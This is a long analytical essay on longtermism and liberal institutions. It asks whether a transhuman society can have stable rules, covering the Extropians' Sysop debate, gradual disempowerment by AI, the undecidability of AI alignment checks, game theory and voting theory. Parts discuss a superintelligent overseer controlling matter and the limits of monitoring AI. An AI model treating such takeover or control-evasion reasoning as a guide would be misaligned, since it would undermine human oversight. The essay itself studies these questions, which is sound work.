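Goldstein and Salib argue that longtermists, who treat improving the very long-run future as a key moral priority, neglect institutions. They illustrate this with Karl Marx, who saw wages being pushed down and capital becoming more concentrated, and predicted a crisis. Instead, markets produced growth and elected governments built welfare states, in ways that nobody could have foreseen in detail.

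The charge of neglect is partly unfair. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) had already argued in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that longtermists should be liberals, particularly when they are uncertain about facts and morals. Goldstein and Salib themselves call longtermists "faint-hearted" liberals and admit that they rarely propose openly illiberal policies.

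It is also debatable whether elections deserve the credit for proving Marx wrong. Germany set up national health insurance in 1883, under a chancellor who answered to the emperor rather than parliament. Acemoglu, whose work supplies the argument about credible promises, attributes shared prosperity mainly to demand for labour. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that post-war businesses needed more workers to grow, while unions and laws made them pay good wages. He knows of no society that sustained shared prosperity without growth in wages and jobs.

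Acemoglu thinks liberal democracy failed to adjust when computers weakened that link. In the United States, the real wages of men with no more than a high school education fell almost every year from 1980 to 2014, through nine presidential elections. Many of these workers wanted unions, minimum wages and job programmes, but the Democratic Party increasingly favoured redistribution through taxes and spending. This weakens the prediction that voters will get help as soon as enough of them need it, but doesn't refute it, because the people who lost out were a minority, whereas Goldstein and Salib expect AI to threaten most voters at once.

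Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people will respond, but not that they will do so peacefully. He objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks they may instead organise against AI long before it can replace them, much as customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. He expects this to make the future less predictable, and thinks it could cause major social conflict.

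Kulveit and colleagues consider corrections but argue that repairing one safeguard can weaken another. For example, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they see and hear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could deal with such problems as they emerge, and adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Much depends on when voters act. While the state still needs their work, they can strike or refuse to serve if a government ignores them. Once machines do everything, they will have only their votes.

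### Final form, default or method?

Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to need updating, perhaps radically, and don't offer a finished constitution. They accept that AI voters, being cheap to create, would ruin elections unless a constitution limited their influence. If the voters, the owners and the kinds of property can all change, liberal institutions keep only their method, which is to use prices to find out what people want and elections to remove bad governments.

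They also defend liberalism as a default, with a hypothetical comparison. Suppose a small group with good morals could try to seize power and end democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of success, and that success would achieve half of all the value that is physically possible. A liberal society is certain to achieve 45 per cent. The coup would achieve only 10 per cent on average, so they choose liberalism, even though only the coup could reach the 50 per cent that MacAskill's definition of viatopia requires.

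The choice is right on those figures, but they leave out the chance that liberal institutions will stop working. If there were a four-in-five chance that elections would lose their force and nothing of value would follow, the liberal option would be worth 9 per cent, slightly less than the coup. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Someone planning a coup should also doubt the 20 per cent, since people who seize power usually believe that their morals are good.

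The evidence supports liberal democracy as a default for as long as voters can remove those in power. It doesn't show that voters will keep this ability once officials, soldiers and workers are all replaceable, and elections alone can't guarantee it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, keeping the law simple enough for people to understand, and giving citizens AI delegates to represent their interests. They also suggest limits on what AI systems may own or decide, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the more companies and states will gain by evading them.

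## Is social structure too flexible to have fixed points?

Even Goldstein and Salib's flexible liberalism has two fixed points, prices and elections. On 3 August 2001, members of the Extropians list argued about whether a transhuman society should have any. Brian Atkins, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted a few lasting rules and a superintelligence to enforce them. Anders Sandberg thought this would be either impossible or stifling.

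The argument grew out of a thread about stem cells. A member signing as Reason had said that a libertarian society can't exist, because somebody must coerce the people who would set up a different system. Atkins (2001) replied that somebody has to control matter in the end, and he didn't want to spend his life defending himself against everyone who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. He asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?"

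### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would control how people use matter anywhere in the Solar System, as a kind of "living peace treaty". The name comes from the system operators who ran electronic bulletin boards. Yudkowsky compared the Sysop to a computer's operating system, which lets each program use its own memory but stops it from overwriting another's. Similarly, the Sysop would do whatever an inhabitant asked, including making her superintelligent, unless she asked it to kill someone, upload someone by force or give her more than her share of resources. She might rarely notice it. In Yudkowsky's example, you can do anything with your own matter until you try to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, when you get an error message.

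Everyone alive at the start would receive an equal share of the Solar System, about one six-billionth. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it enough computing power to live on. People who copied themselves would therefore divide only their own wealth, which would avoid the land grab that threatens Goertzel's city-states.

Yudkowsky had two reasons for expecting a Sysop. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which software people live peacefully in separate communities called polises, and supposed that each new superintelligence founds its own polis. First, most would be peaceful, but eventually one would be an aggressor and destroy every polis without impregnable defences. If one new superintelligence in 1,000 were an aggressor, the chance of at least one among 5,000 would be over 99 per cent. Second, if every polis did have impregnable defences, nobody could stop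 the rulers of a "hell polis" from torturing trillions of people inside it.

Together, these arguments cover the case where attack beats defence and the case where it doesn't. They show that isolated polises need some common enforcement, but not that a single mind must provide it. For example, a league of older polises might inspect each new one, if its members could agree and stay ahead of the newcomers.

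Yudkowsky predicted that a benevolent superintelligence would choose this scenario, and he did not want programmers to build it in. Jim Fehlinger, another list member, asked what would happen if the Sysop mutated in some unforeseen way over an eternity. Yudkowsky replied that it would give up the role if the arrangement stopped serving people well. In a similar answer to Reason, Atkins wrote that people could get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was the most benevolent thing to do. But this is little help if the Sysop's own judgement has gone wrong.

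### "Stable states are dead states"

Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, answered Atkins's question by saying, "Stable states are dead states". He suggested that society could instead keep growing and changing for ever. Disasters would happen, but countermeasures would emerge too.

Atkins replied that afternoon that he wanted stability only in an underlying layer of services that would stop society from sliding towards extinction. He compared it to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things but doesn't limit what grows on top of it.

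This distinction can be stated in terms of fixed points by splitting a society's organisation, *s*, into its base rules, *b*, and everything else, *g*. Sandberg's slogan means that a living society never has *F*(*b*, *g*) = (*b*, *g*). Atkins can agree, because he needs only *F*(*b*, *g*) = (*b*, *g*′), where *g*′ may differ from *g* in every generation. A human body is somewhat similar, since it replaces most of its cells over a lifetime but must keep its temperature close to 37 degrees.

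Atkins's example, the Constitution of 1787, also shows that a base rule can be bad, because it required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Americans abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, after a civil war. A Sysop would prevent such a war, so a bad rule would last until the Sysop recognised the mistake. Some base rules also settle much more than others, since a permanent division of the Solar System decides who starts out rich, while a ban on killing leaves most of society open.

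Yudkowsky later became more cautious about choosing such rules in advance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he still liked the idea of a small set of background rules that would work like laws of nature and be simple enough for people to learn. But he advised programmers not to build them into the first system, partly because such rules are harder to remove later than to add.

### Threats that no computation can identify

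Sandberg's first objection to the Sysop was that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. An overseer must either let them through or confine everybody to the small range of technology and culture that it can check. Atkins asked for an example of an undecidable threat.

Mathematicians had one already. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, says that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which adapts easily to Sandberg's case:

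1. Suppose the Sysop has a checker that always says correctly whether a program will ever do harm.
2. Take any program P and any input, and write a new program that first runs P on that input in isolation. If P ever stops, the new program releases a plague.
3. The new program is harmful if P stops and harmless if P runs for ever, so the checker's verdict also tells us whether P stops.
4. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell this for every program and input. The checker therefore can't exist.

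Atkins thought the Sysop could find out what anything smaller than itself does by simulating it. But running a program for a billion steps doesn't show what it will do on the next step. He could answer that real machines have finite memory, so each must eventually stop or repeat itself, and a large enough simulator could run until that happens. In the worst case this would take hopelessly long, because just 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

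A Sysop needn't judge every possible program, however. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system for alignment, but argue that developers can build aligned ones from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. They would also require every system to reach a final state in a finite number of steps. If a Sysop allowed only designs like these, its citizens would be safer, but they would face the drawback Sandberg described, since the Sysop would have to forbid many harmless designs that it couldn't verify.

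The Sysop could also let people run what they like and intervene only when someone is about to do harm, as in Yudkowsky's laser example. In a 2002 exchange with Eugene Leitl, Yudkowsky argued that most violations should be easy to detect because they involve interfering with someone else's property. This is plausible for lasers, but much less so for a message that persuades millions of people to edit their own minds. Such a message interferes with nobody's property, and the Sysop would have to decide whether it was manipulation or a good argument.

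Sandberg also worried that the Sysop might run into something fatal while looking for threats, and that everyone else would die too because it had kept them from dispersing. Atkins answered that the Sysop would warn everyone it could. That would help only people who had time to act on the warning and somewhere to go.

The theorem rules out a perfect guard, but it doesn't show that people would be safer with no guard. Most people are better off with a virus scanner installed, even though no scanner can recognise every possible virus.

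### A monitor that grows with its society

Sandberg also objected that an enlightened despot needs to know what all his subjects want, which no human ruler can know. An AI might manage it, but only by processing about as much information as the rest of society combined, and it would have to become more complex whenever anything in society did. Either growth would stop, or society would end up spending most of its resources on monitoring itself.

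Atkins thought the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its territory. It would have to evaluate each new thing only once, because it could then store the "recipe". It could also place copies of itself wherever people settled, so he expected its cost to be fairly stable, like that of electricity or government today.

Who is right depends on what the Sysop must watch. If it can watch each agent separately, using a fixed amount of resources per agent, its share of total resources stays the same however large the population grows. If danger comes from what agents do together, the resources it needs grow much faster than the population. Going from a thousand agents to a million multiplies the number of pairs by about a million, from 499,500 to about 500 billion. Stored recipes don't cover new combinations of agents, or agents who have learned something since their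 last inspection.

Leitl estimated that monitoring would take 90 per cent of all resources or more. He reasoned that the monitor must be cleverer than the cleverest agent, keep a copy beside every agent, and work out the distant consequences of what each one does. Yudkowsky rejected most of these assumptions, but he also questioned whether losing that much would matter. If citizens had 10<sup>51</sup> bytes of memory between them instead of 10<sup>52</sup>, he thought the loss would feel more like 2 per cent than 90. That fits a logarithmic scale, since 51 is about 98 per cent of 52. Someone who already has more than she can use may well agree, but anyone who thinks a society is better the more happy people it contains would object that a tenth of the resources can support only a tenth as many people.

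In 2002, Sandberg raised a further problem when replying to a passage Hal Finney had quoted from the novel *Ventus*, in which an AI arranges citizens' meetings so that they never come into serious conflict. Sandberg pointed out that the AI must solve an immense optimisation problem in real time. If it prevents every bad encounter, society may get stuck in an arrangement that no small change improves, even though a painful change would lead to something much better. This is a good objection to an AI that manages people's lives, but it hardly applies to Atkins's Sysop, which would let people quarrel freely and intervene only against coercion.

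### The sandpile and the last disaster

Sandberg called his alternative a self-organised critical state, a term from physics. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988), in *Self-organized criticality*, explain it with a pile of sand. As you add grains one at a time, the pile gets steeper until it reaches a critical slope, where a single extra grain may set off a slide. A pile that starts out steeper collapses to the same slope, so the sand reaches the critical state without anyone having to adjust anything.

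A later review, also called *Self-organized criticality*, describes a simple version on a square grid of boxes. At each step a grain falls into a random box. When a box holds four grains, it passes one to each of its four neighbours, and grains that go over the edge leave the grid. A neighbour may then reach four grains and do the same. Usually little happens, but sometimes one grain starts an avalanche that crosses the whole grid.

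Bak and colleagues simulated a closely related model on a 50 by 50 grid and counted the avalanches of each size. The count was roughly proportional to 1/size, so avalanches ten times as large were about a tenth as common, and there was no typical size. The pattern held when they removed up to a quarter of the links between neighbours.

Sandberg compared inventions and conflicts to grains of sand, and disasters to avalanches. He gave no evidence that societies behave like this, and admitted that his sketch was messy and hard to analyse. The model also fits his slogan badly, because a sandpile's critical state is an attractor. The pile reaches that state from almost any starting point and then stays there. Individual grains never settle, but the pile's average slope and the frequency of its avalanches stop changing. A society that worked this way would have a constant average rate of disasters,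 even though none of its institutions would be permanent.

How bad that is depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose they range from 10 deaths to 10 billion. If their frequency falls as 1/size, as on the grid, disasters that kill 10 to 100 people are as common as those that kill 1 billion to 10 billion, and one disaster in nine kills more than a billion. If it falls as 1/size<sup>2</sup>, only about one in 100 million does. Nobody knows the right exponent for a society of transhuman agents, or whether any such rule would hold.

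Unlike humanity, the sandpile also can't be destroyed, because the experimenter can go on adding sand after an avalanche has swept the whole grid. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, disasters from which humanity would never recover, Bostrom argued that our handling of technologies like nanotechnology and machine intelligence may decide whether we have a future. Countermeasures can't emerge after a disaster that leaves nobody to devise them. Atkins asked Sandberg for other scenarios and said that gambling didn't count as one. He wrote that avoiding nuclear war so far doesn't mean we would survive once six billion people each had far greater powers.

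Sandberg could reply that settlements far apart are like separate sandpiles, because an avalanche in one doesn't spread to the next. Distance would help against a plague or an accident, but not against an aggressor that travels. Even so, for his society to last, the risk of a final disaster has to keep falling. At a constant 10 per cent per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 1 in 38,000. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving that long is about 81 per cent, and it hardly drops in later centuries.

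Most of a Sysop's risk comes at the beginning. A Sysop with a 20 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and no danger afterwards, would do about as well as Sandberg's society with the falling risk. So occasional disasters are tolerable if people learn quickly enough to keep making a fatal one less likely, and Atkins's plan is better only if its builders are very unlikely to get it wrong. Neither Sandberg nor Atkins gave any figures.

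### Islands of stability

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels give a fuller account of a society without permanent structures. They imagine a future in which many different intelligences, some human and some not, form overlapping, fluid institutions and cooperate only when they want to.

*Living Cognitive Society* (2016) applies the idea to the present. It argues that people tend to describe society as a series of stable hierarchies, when hierarchies are only temporary "islands of stability". Integration and disintegration are always under way. In integration, some members coordinate more closely with one another than with outsiders, until they form a recognisable unit such as a company or a state. In disintegration, that coordination weakens until the unit's boundary disappears. The balance between the two processes makes society "viscous",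 somewhere between solid and liquid.

They expect social structure to become more liquid because change is accelerating, everything is more closely connected, and people keep altering the society that shapes them. The P2P Foundation's *Society as a Living Cognitive System* quotes their conclusion that no stable structure, including a world government, could outweigh these pressures. Veitas and Weinbaum (2015) had already written that such a system can't be designed or controlled hierarchically.

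This forecast comes from general ideas about complex systems and isn't tested against the histories of actual institutions. It also depends on change continuing to accelerate. If discoveries ran out, one of the main pressures towards fluidity would disappear. Close connections could also make a hierarchy more durable, by letting its rulers see and reach everybody. Whether such control could become permanent is a question about lock-in.

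Veitas and Weinbaum compare stability to what appears in a photograph. Cars and people are clear in a short exposure but vanish in a very long one. Similarly, transhuman agents may live at very different speeds, so an institution that seems permanent to a very fast mind could seem short-lived to slower ones.

The fluid world that Veitas and Weinbaum described in 2014 also has a fixed point. They assume abundance and treat survival as a baseline that everyone can take for granted, whereas Atkins would have asked who guarantees it.

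### No short list of societies

The Brazilian philosopher and legal theorist Roberto Mangabeira Unger reached a related view through his disagreement with Marxism. In *False Necessity* (Unger, 2004; first published in 1987), he tries to explain why a society has its institutions without implying that it had to have them. Like Marx, he separates the basic framework of a society from the routine activity within it. But he denies that frameworks come from a short list, such as feudalism, capitalism and communism, or that they succeed one another in a fixed order.

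Unger also thinks frameworks differ in how easily people can change them. Some last mainly because they keep people from imagining an alternative, while others make questioning and rebuilding them a normal part of life. On this view, a framework's durability depends partly on its design. A constitution with an easy amendment procedure and frequent local experiments is easier to change than a caste system, even if both have lasted equally long.

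If Unger is right, nobody can find the best society by ruling out the known types one by one. But even if a great variety of societies is possible, only a few of them may be able to last.

The variety of social structures may also have limits that hold whatever the members are like. A member of the Extropians list who signed as Technotranscendence (2002) doubted that any social system could last for ever, unless its members were so simple or so isolated that nothing interesting happened between them. But Technotranscendence also predicted that changing human nature would bring new limits, some of them structural. The example given was the neorealist theory of international relations, according to which states with no authority above them behave in similar ways whether they are democracies or dictatorships. If that holds for minds in general, a society of transhuman agents might repeat some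 patterns of much older societies.

Even Unger wanted some things to stay fixed. He proposed "destabilisation rights", which would let citizens break open institutions that had become closed to challenge. He also proposed "immunity rights", a kind of base layer that would protect each person's basic security so that nobody had to fear constant political change.

### Peoples who changed their politics with the seasons

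The best-known recent evidence that people can change their social order at will comes from *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow. They reject the familiar story in which small bands of equals gave way to farming, then cities, then kings. They argue that people have long experimented with different social arrangements, and that some peoples had two at once.

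Their examples include the Nambikwara of Brazil, whom Claude Lévi-Strauss described in the 1940s. In the dry season they travelled in small bands under chiefs who gave orders. In the rainy season they gathered in villages, where the same chiefs relied on persuasion and example. Among the Cheyenne and Lakota of the North American plains, a police force kept order during the great buffalo hunts and could whip people who disobeyed. After the season, people split into small groups and the force lost its powers. Police duty rotated, so people who gave orders one year might have to follow them the next.

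Graeber and Wengrow think such peoples knew from experience that they could live differently. They name three basic freedoms: to move away, to disobey, and to create new social relationships. They are most interested in how most of humanity lost these freedoms and got stuck with one kind of order.

Critics have attacked the book's evidence and its omissions. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2021), in *Digging for Utopia*, compared several of its claims about early cities with the research it cites and found that the research supports them much less than the book suggests. The historian Walter Scheidel (2022), in *Resetting History's Dial?*, objected that the book pays too little attention to material conditions and so has trouble explaining why hierarchical farming states came to dominate most of the world.

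Neither criticism refutes the seasonal cases, but there are few of them, and most come from outsiders' reports. They also show less flexibility than they seem to. A people that alternates between two social orders never reaches a fixed point if *F* covers half a year, because each order leads to the other. But if *F* covers a whole year, the cycle is itself a fixed point, because the same order returns each year, as the hunting police did every summer.

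The alternation also depended on circumstances that transhuman agents may not share. A police officer on the plains lost his power when the camp broke up, because he too had to leave to find food. Machines would not need to find food, so they could stay at their posts all winter.

### Which claim do these arguments support?

"No fixed points" could mean that no social structure lasts, that many could last, or that none is best. The arguments support these three claims to very different degrees.

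| Argument | Claim it supports | How far |
|---|---|---|
| Some threats are undecidable | Nothing lasts | No guard can guarantee an arrangement for ever, but one may still last very long |
| A monitor must grow with society | Nothing lasts | Only if growth continues and the cost of watching rises faster than resources |
| Self-organised criticality | Nothing lasts | True of the details, but the overall pattern is stable |
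| Veitas and Weinbaum's fluid society | Nothing lasts | Only if change keeps accelerating, and only by some clocks |
| Unger's rejection of a short list | Many things could last | It shows variety, and leaves open how many societies can sustain themselves |
| Graeber and Wengrow's seasonal peoples | Many things could last | It shows that the same people can keep up two orders, at least in small societies |

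None of them gives much support to the claim that no social arrangement is best. Veitas and Weinbaum say that no single worldview is objectively best, but they assume this without arguing for it. A proper argument would have to start with agents who want different things and show that no arrangement is best, which is a task for game theory and voting theory.

The case for "nothing lasts" is strongest against a complete blueprint, such as a list of Finney's welfare entitlements for superintelligences. It is weak against a base layer, which advocates of fluidity tend to reintroduce themselves, whether as guaranteed survival or as immunity rights. Sandberg instead relied on dispersal and on countermeasures that nobody has planned. His proposal is the only one here that would do without a fixed point, provided that someone survives the first few disasters and can learn from them.

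## What do game theory and voting theory say about stable arrangements?

Sandberg, Unger and the others argued about fixed points mostly from analogy and history, but one version of the question has a mathematical answer. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. A finite game has a fixed set of players, a finite list of strategies for each player, and a definite payoff to every player for each combination of strategies.

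In his proof, Nash mapped each combination of strategies, one per player, to the set of combinations in which every player makes a best reply to the others' original strategies. He let players choose among their options at random, with any probabilities, so the combinations form a continuous space. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees a fixed point, meaning a combination that belongs to its own set of best replies. No player can gain by switching away from that combination alone.

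If a society faces the same game in every generation, and its members change their conduct only when they gain by it, then an equilibrium also satisfies *F*(*s*) = *s*. So the claim that there are "no fixed points", taken literally, is false for any finite game that stays the same.

This weakens Sandberg's argument less than it seems to, because an equilibrium can involve constant movement. For example, a smuggler can land at either of two harbours, and a customs officer can watch only one. If the smuggler always used the same harbour, the officer would watch it and the smuggler would move. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with even odds. They keep switching harbours, but over the long run each picks each harbour about half the time.

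Nash's proof that equilibria exist doesn't show that players will find one, or that they will like it if they do. He noted that different equilibria of the same game may give the players different payoffs. Two drivers who meet on a road with no rules have three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side at random, which gets them past each other only half the time. A public forecast that everyone will keep left could be enough to make everyone do so. A designer's main difficulty is that there are usually too many equilibria, and most games of interest have far more than three.

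### How repetition multiplies the possibilities

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round.

Now let them play again and again with no known last round. Their discount factor, δ, is how much a point in the next round is worth to them today. It is close to 1 for patient players who expect to keep meeting, and close to 0 for players who expect to be gone tomorrow. Each threatens to defect for ever after the other's first defection. A player who always cooperates then gets

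3 + 3δ + 3δ<sup>2</sup> + … = 3/(1 − δ),

while one who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. The threat is also credible, because once both players defect for ever, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

The same threat can hold much less attractive arrangements in place:

| Arrangement | Average payoffs | Lowest discount factor, roughly |
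|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.5 |
| The second player always cooperates, and the first defects every other round | 4 and 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Both defect, except in every tenth round | 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.93 |
| Both always defect | 1 and 1 | Any |

The second player accepts exploitation because resisting would earn only 1 a round. In the third arrangement, both players would be better off if they cooperated every day, but a player who started doing so alone would get 0 that day and trigger the punishment.

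Economists call the general result the folk theorem. A payoff is "individually rational" for a player if it is at least the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, which is 1 in this example. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are individually rational for everyone. Players can sustain nearly the same range even when they know which round is last, if the game is long and they have a small doubt about what the others want.

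People who live for millennia may take better care of the distant future, as Goldstein and Salib hoped, but patience alone doesn't improve the set of equilibria. In the table, players with a discount factor of 0.6 can sustain full cooperation but are too impatient to sustain the exploitative and wasteful arrangements, while players with a discount factor of 0.99 can sustain all four arrangements. Minds that live very long, or interact thousands of times a second, should therefore expect more possible social orders than we have, including more bad ones.

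The folk theorem also guarantees little to the weak. If a coalition of superintelligences could take everything a person owns, the worst they could impose on her is destitution. An arrangement that leaves her barely alive is then individually rational for her, and the others could sustain it indefinitely.

With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin needed a further condition, called full dimensionality. Roughly, the players' payoffs must be able to vary independently, so that the others can punish one player and reward those who help punish. A family of copies with identical goals violates this condition, since whatever hurts one hurts them all, so the theorem as they stated it doesn't cover a society with such families.

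### Agents who read each other's code

Cooperation in repeated games depends on the threat of future punishment. Software agents may be able to do without that threat, because they can inspect each other before they act. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, analyses games in which each player submits a program, a computer runs them all, and any program can read the others as text. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

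If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

Tennenholtz extended this to any number of players. His general program contains a target strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others carry out that player's punishment. The players can therefore sustain any individually rational payoffs that they could reach by choosing their strategies independently.

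The stable arrangements again include unfair bargains. Both players could submit a program under which, if the two texts match, the second player cooperates and the first cooperates only half the time. The first player's expected payoff is then 4 and the second's is 1.5, as in the exploitative arrangement above, and the second player still can't do better by submitting a different program.

These equilibria are also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if somebody from another community writes a slightly different version of the matching program, the two versions will defect against each other. An extra space would be enough. Researchers have found two main ways around this:

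- A program can cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It looks as though two such programs would wait for each other for ever, but Critch and colleagues showed that they do cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. This is hard to use on large neural networks, because it may be impossible to prove much about what they will do.
- A program can run its opponent and copy what it does. To stop the two from simulating each other without end, each program cooperates outright with some small probability. At 5 per cent, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

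The simulation method becomes difficult with three players because each program must simulate two others, which must each simulate two more. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when to stop. This recovered almost all of Tennenholtz's range. They also proved that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't reach the full range.

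In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied how cooperation depends on what agents know about each other, by giving programs only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and led to more cooperation when strategies that scored well became more common over time. Reading each other's code lets agents trust each other to keep a bargain, but it doesn't determine which bargain they make, and they note that mutual defection remains an equilibrium even under full transparency.

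### Can a majority choose?

Agents who face many possible arrangements could put the choice to a vote. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo must decide how to treat people who copy themselves, and rank three policies as follows:

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Free copying | Licences | Divided votes |
| Second choice | Divided votes | Free copying | Licences |
| Third choice | Licences | Divided votes | Free copying |

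Ben and Cleo prefer licences to free copying. Ada and Cleo prefer divided votes to licences. Ada and Ben prefer free copying to divided votes. Each policy loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

Whoever sets the order of voting can get any result. Someone who wants free copying can hold the vote between licences and divided votes first, then put the winner against free copying. If the voting never stops, and somebody in each generation proposes the policy that can beat the current one, then *F* has no fixed point. Nash's theorem still holds, but it applies only once somebody has specified who may propose what and when the voting ends.

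This example supports the claim that nothing is best, and does so better than anything the advocates of fluidity offered. It shows that majority preference may fail to pick a winner, but leaves open whether another standard could. Ada, Ben and Cleo might agree on one that considers how strongly each of them feels.

With only three policies, a cycle could be an unlucky accident. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when policies can vary continuously, accidents of this kind are normal. His theorem, in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), applies under these conditions:

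- Each policy is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, such as the levels of two taxes.
- Each voter has a favourite point and always prefers a nearer policy to a farther one.
- People vote honestly on two policies at a time, and the majority wins.

If policies all lie on a single line, the median voter's favourite beats every other policy in a majority vote. But a social order has far more than one dimension. With more than one dimension, either some policy can't lose to any other, which requires an unusually symmetrical pattern of voters' favourites, or a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

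McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, later relaxed the distance condition. The paper requires only that voters' preferences be continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences, even locally. The agenda can then lead almost anywhere, including to policies that everyone likes less than the starting policy.

A series of majority votes can leave every voter worse off. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo own 34, 33 and 33 units of computing power, and each cares only about their own share. Ben and Cleo vote to change the shares to 0, 40 and 40, wasting the rest. Ada and Cleo then vote for 10, 0 and 50, and finally Ada and Ben vote for 20, 10 and 0. Two of the three gained from each vote, but all three now have less than they started with. A designer who can't find the best arrangement could still usefully forbid the last one, since all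 three would prefer the first.

### Limits on the chaos

In McKelvey's model, voters compare only the two policies in front of them. The three voters would have done better to look ahead, and Ben and Cleo would have rejected the first proposal if they had seen where it led. Agents much more intelligent than us should be harder to mislead in this way, unless the person who sets the agenda is more intelligent than they are.

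Geometry also limits how far each vote can move policy away from the centre. In two dimensions, a median line has no more than half of the voters' favourite policies on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A proposal can beat the current policy only if it is no more than one yolk's diameter farther from the yolk's centre than the current policy is. If the yolk is 2 units across, moving a policy from the centre to a point 20 units away takes at least ten successive votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, conclude that voting pulls policy strongly towards the centre and that plausible agendas will probably end near it.

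When many voters' favourites lie evenly around a central point, all the median lines pass close to that point, so the yolk is small. The yolk is large when voters form three equal blocs with very different favourites. A society of millions could therefore be as easy to manipulate as a committee of three if most of its members belonged to a few families of copies that always vote together.

Scholars disagree about how often voting cycles occur among real voters. The political scientist William Riker thought they occur regularly, while Gerry Mackie argued that they hardly matter in practice. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstated his case. Some theorists hope that discussion makes people's preferences fit together better, but Ingham finds neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence to expect this. His conclusion casts some doubt on Goldstein and Salib's expectation that elections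 and debate will become more useful as minds become more varied.

### Rules that hold a decision in place

Legislatures rarely cycle through the same proposals for long, and one likely reason is that their rules restrict what members can propose. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle analysed this in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), using a model in which voters decide on one dimension at a time.

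Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo now set two budgets. Ada wants to spend 20 on policing and 80 on research, Ben wants 50 and 30, and Cleo wants 90 and 60. If each proposal may change only one budget, they settle on the two medians, 50 for policing and 60 for research. Cutting policing to 40 would please Ada but not the others, and every other single change also fails. But if a proposal may change both budgets, Ada and Ben will pass 40 for policing and 55 for research, which is closer to what each of them wants. The original budgets were stable because each proposal could change only one of them.

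Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, objected that this only moves the problem from policies to rules. People choose their rules too, and those who keep losing under one set will try to bring in another. If their preferences over policies have no equilibrium, their preferences over rules won't either. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes", which change more slowly than policies but still change.

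A rule can survive because each member expects to lose more from what follows its repeal than from the rule itself. In the example, Ada and Ben have the votes to abolish the restriction and pass their budget. But once the restriction is gone, Cleo can offer Ben 60 and 50, which both of them prefer to 40 and 55, and Ada ends up worse off than under the restriction. If she foresees this, she will vote to keep it, even though that means giving up a victory today.

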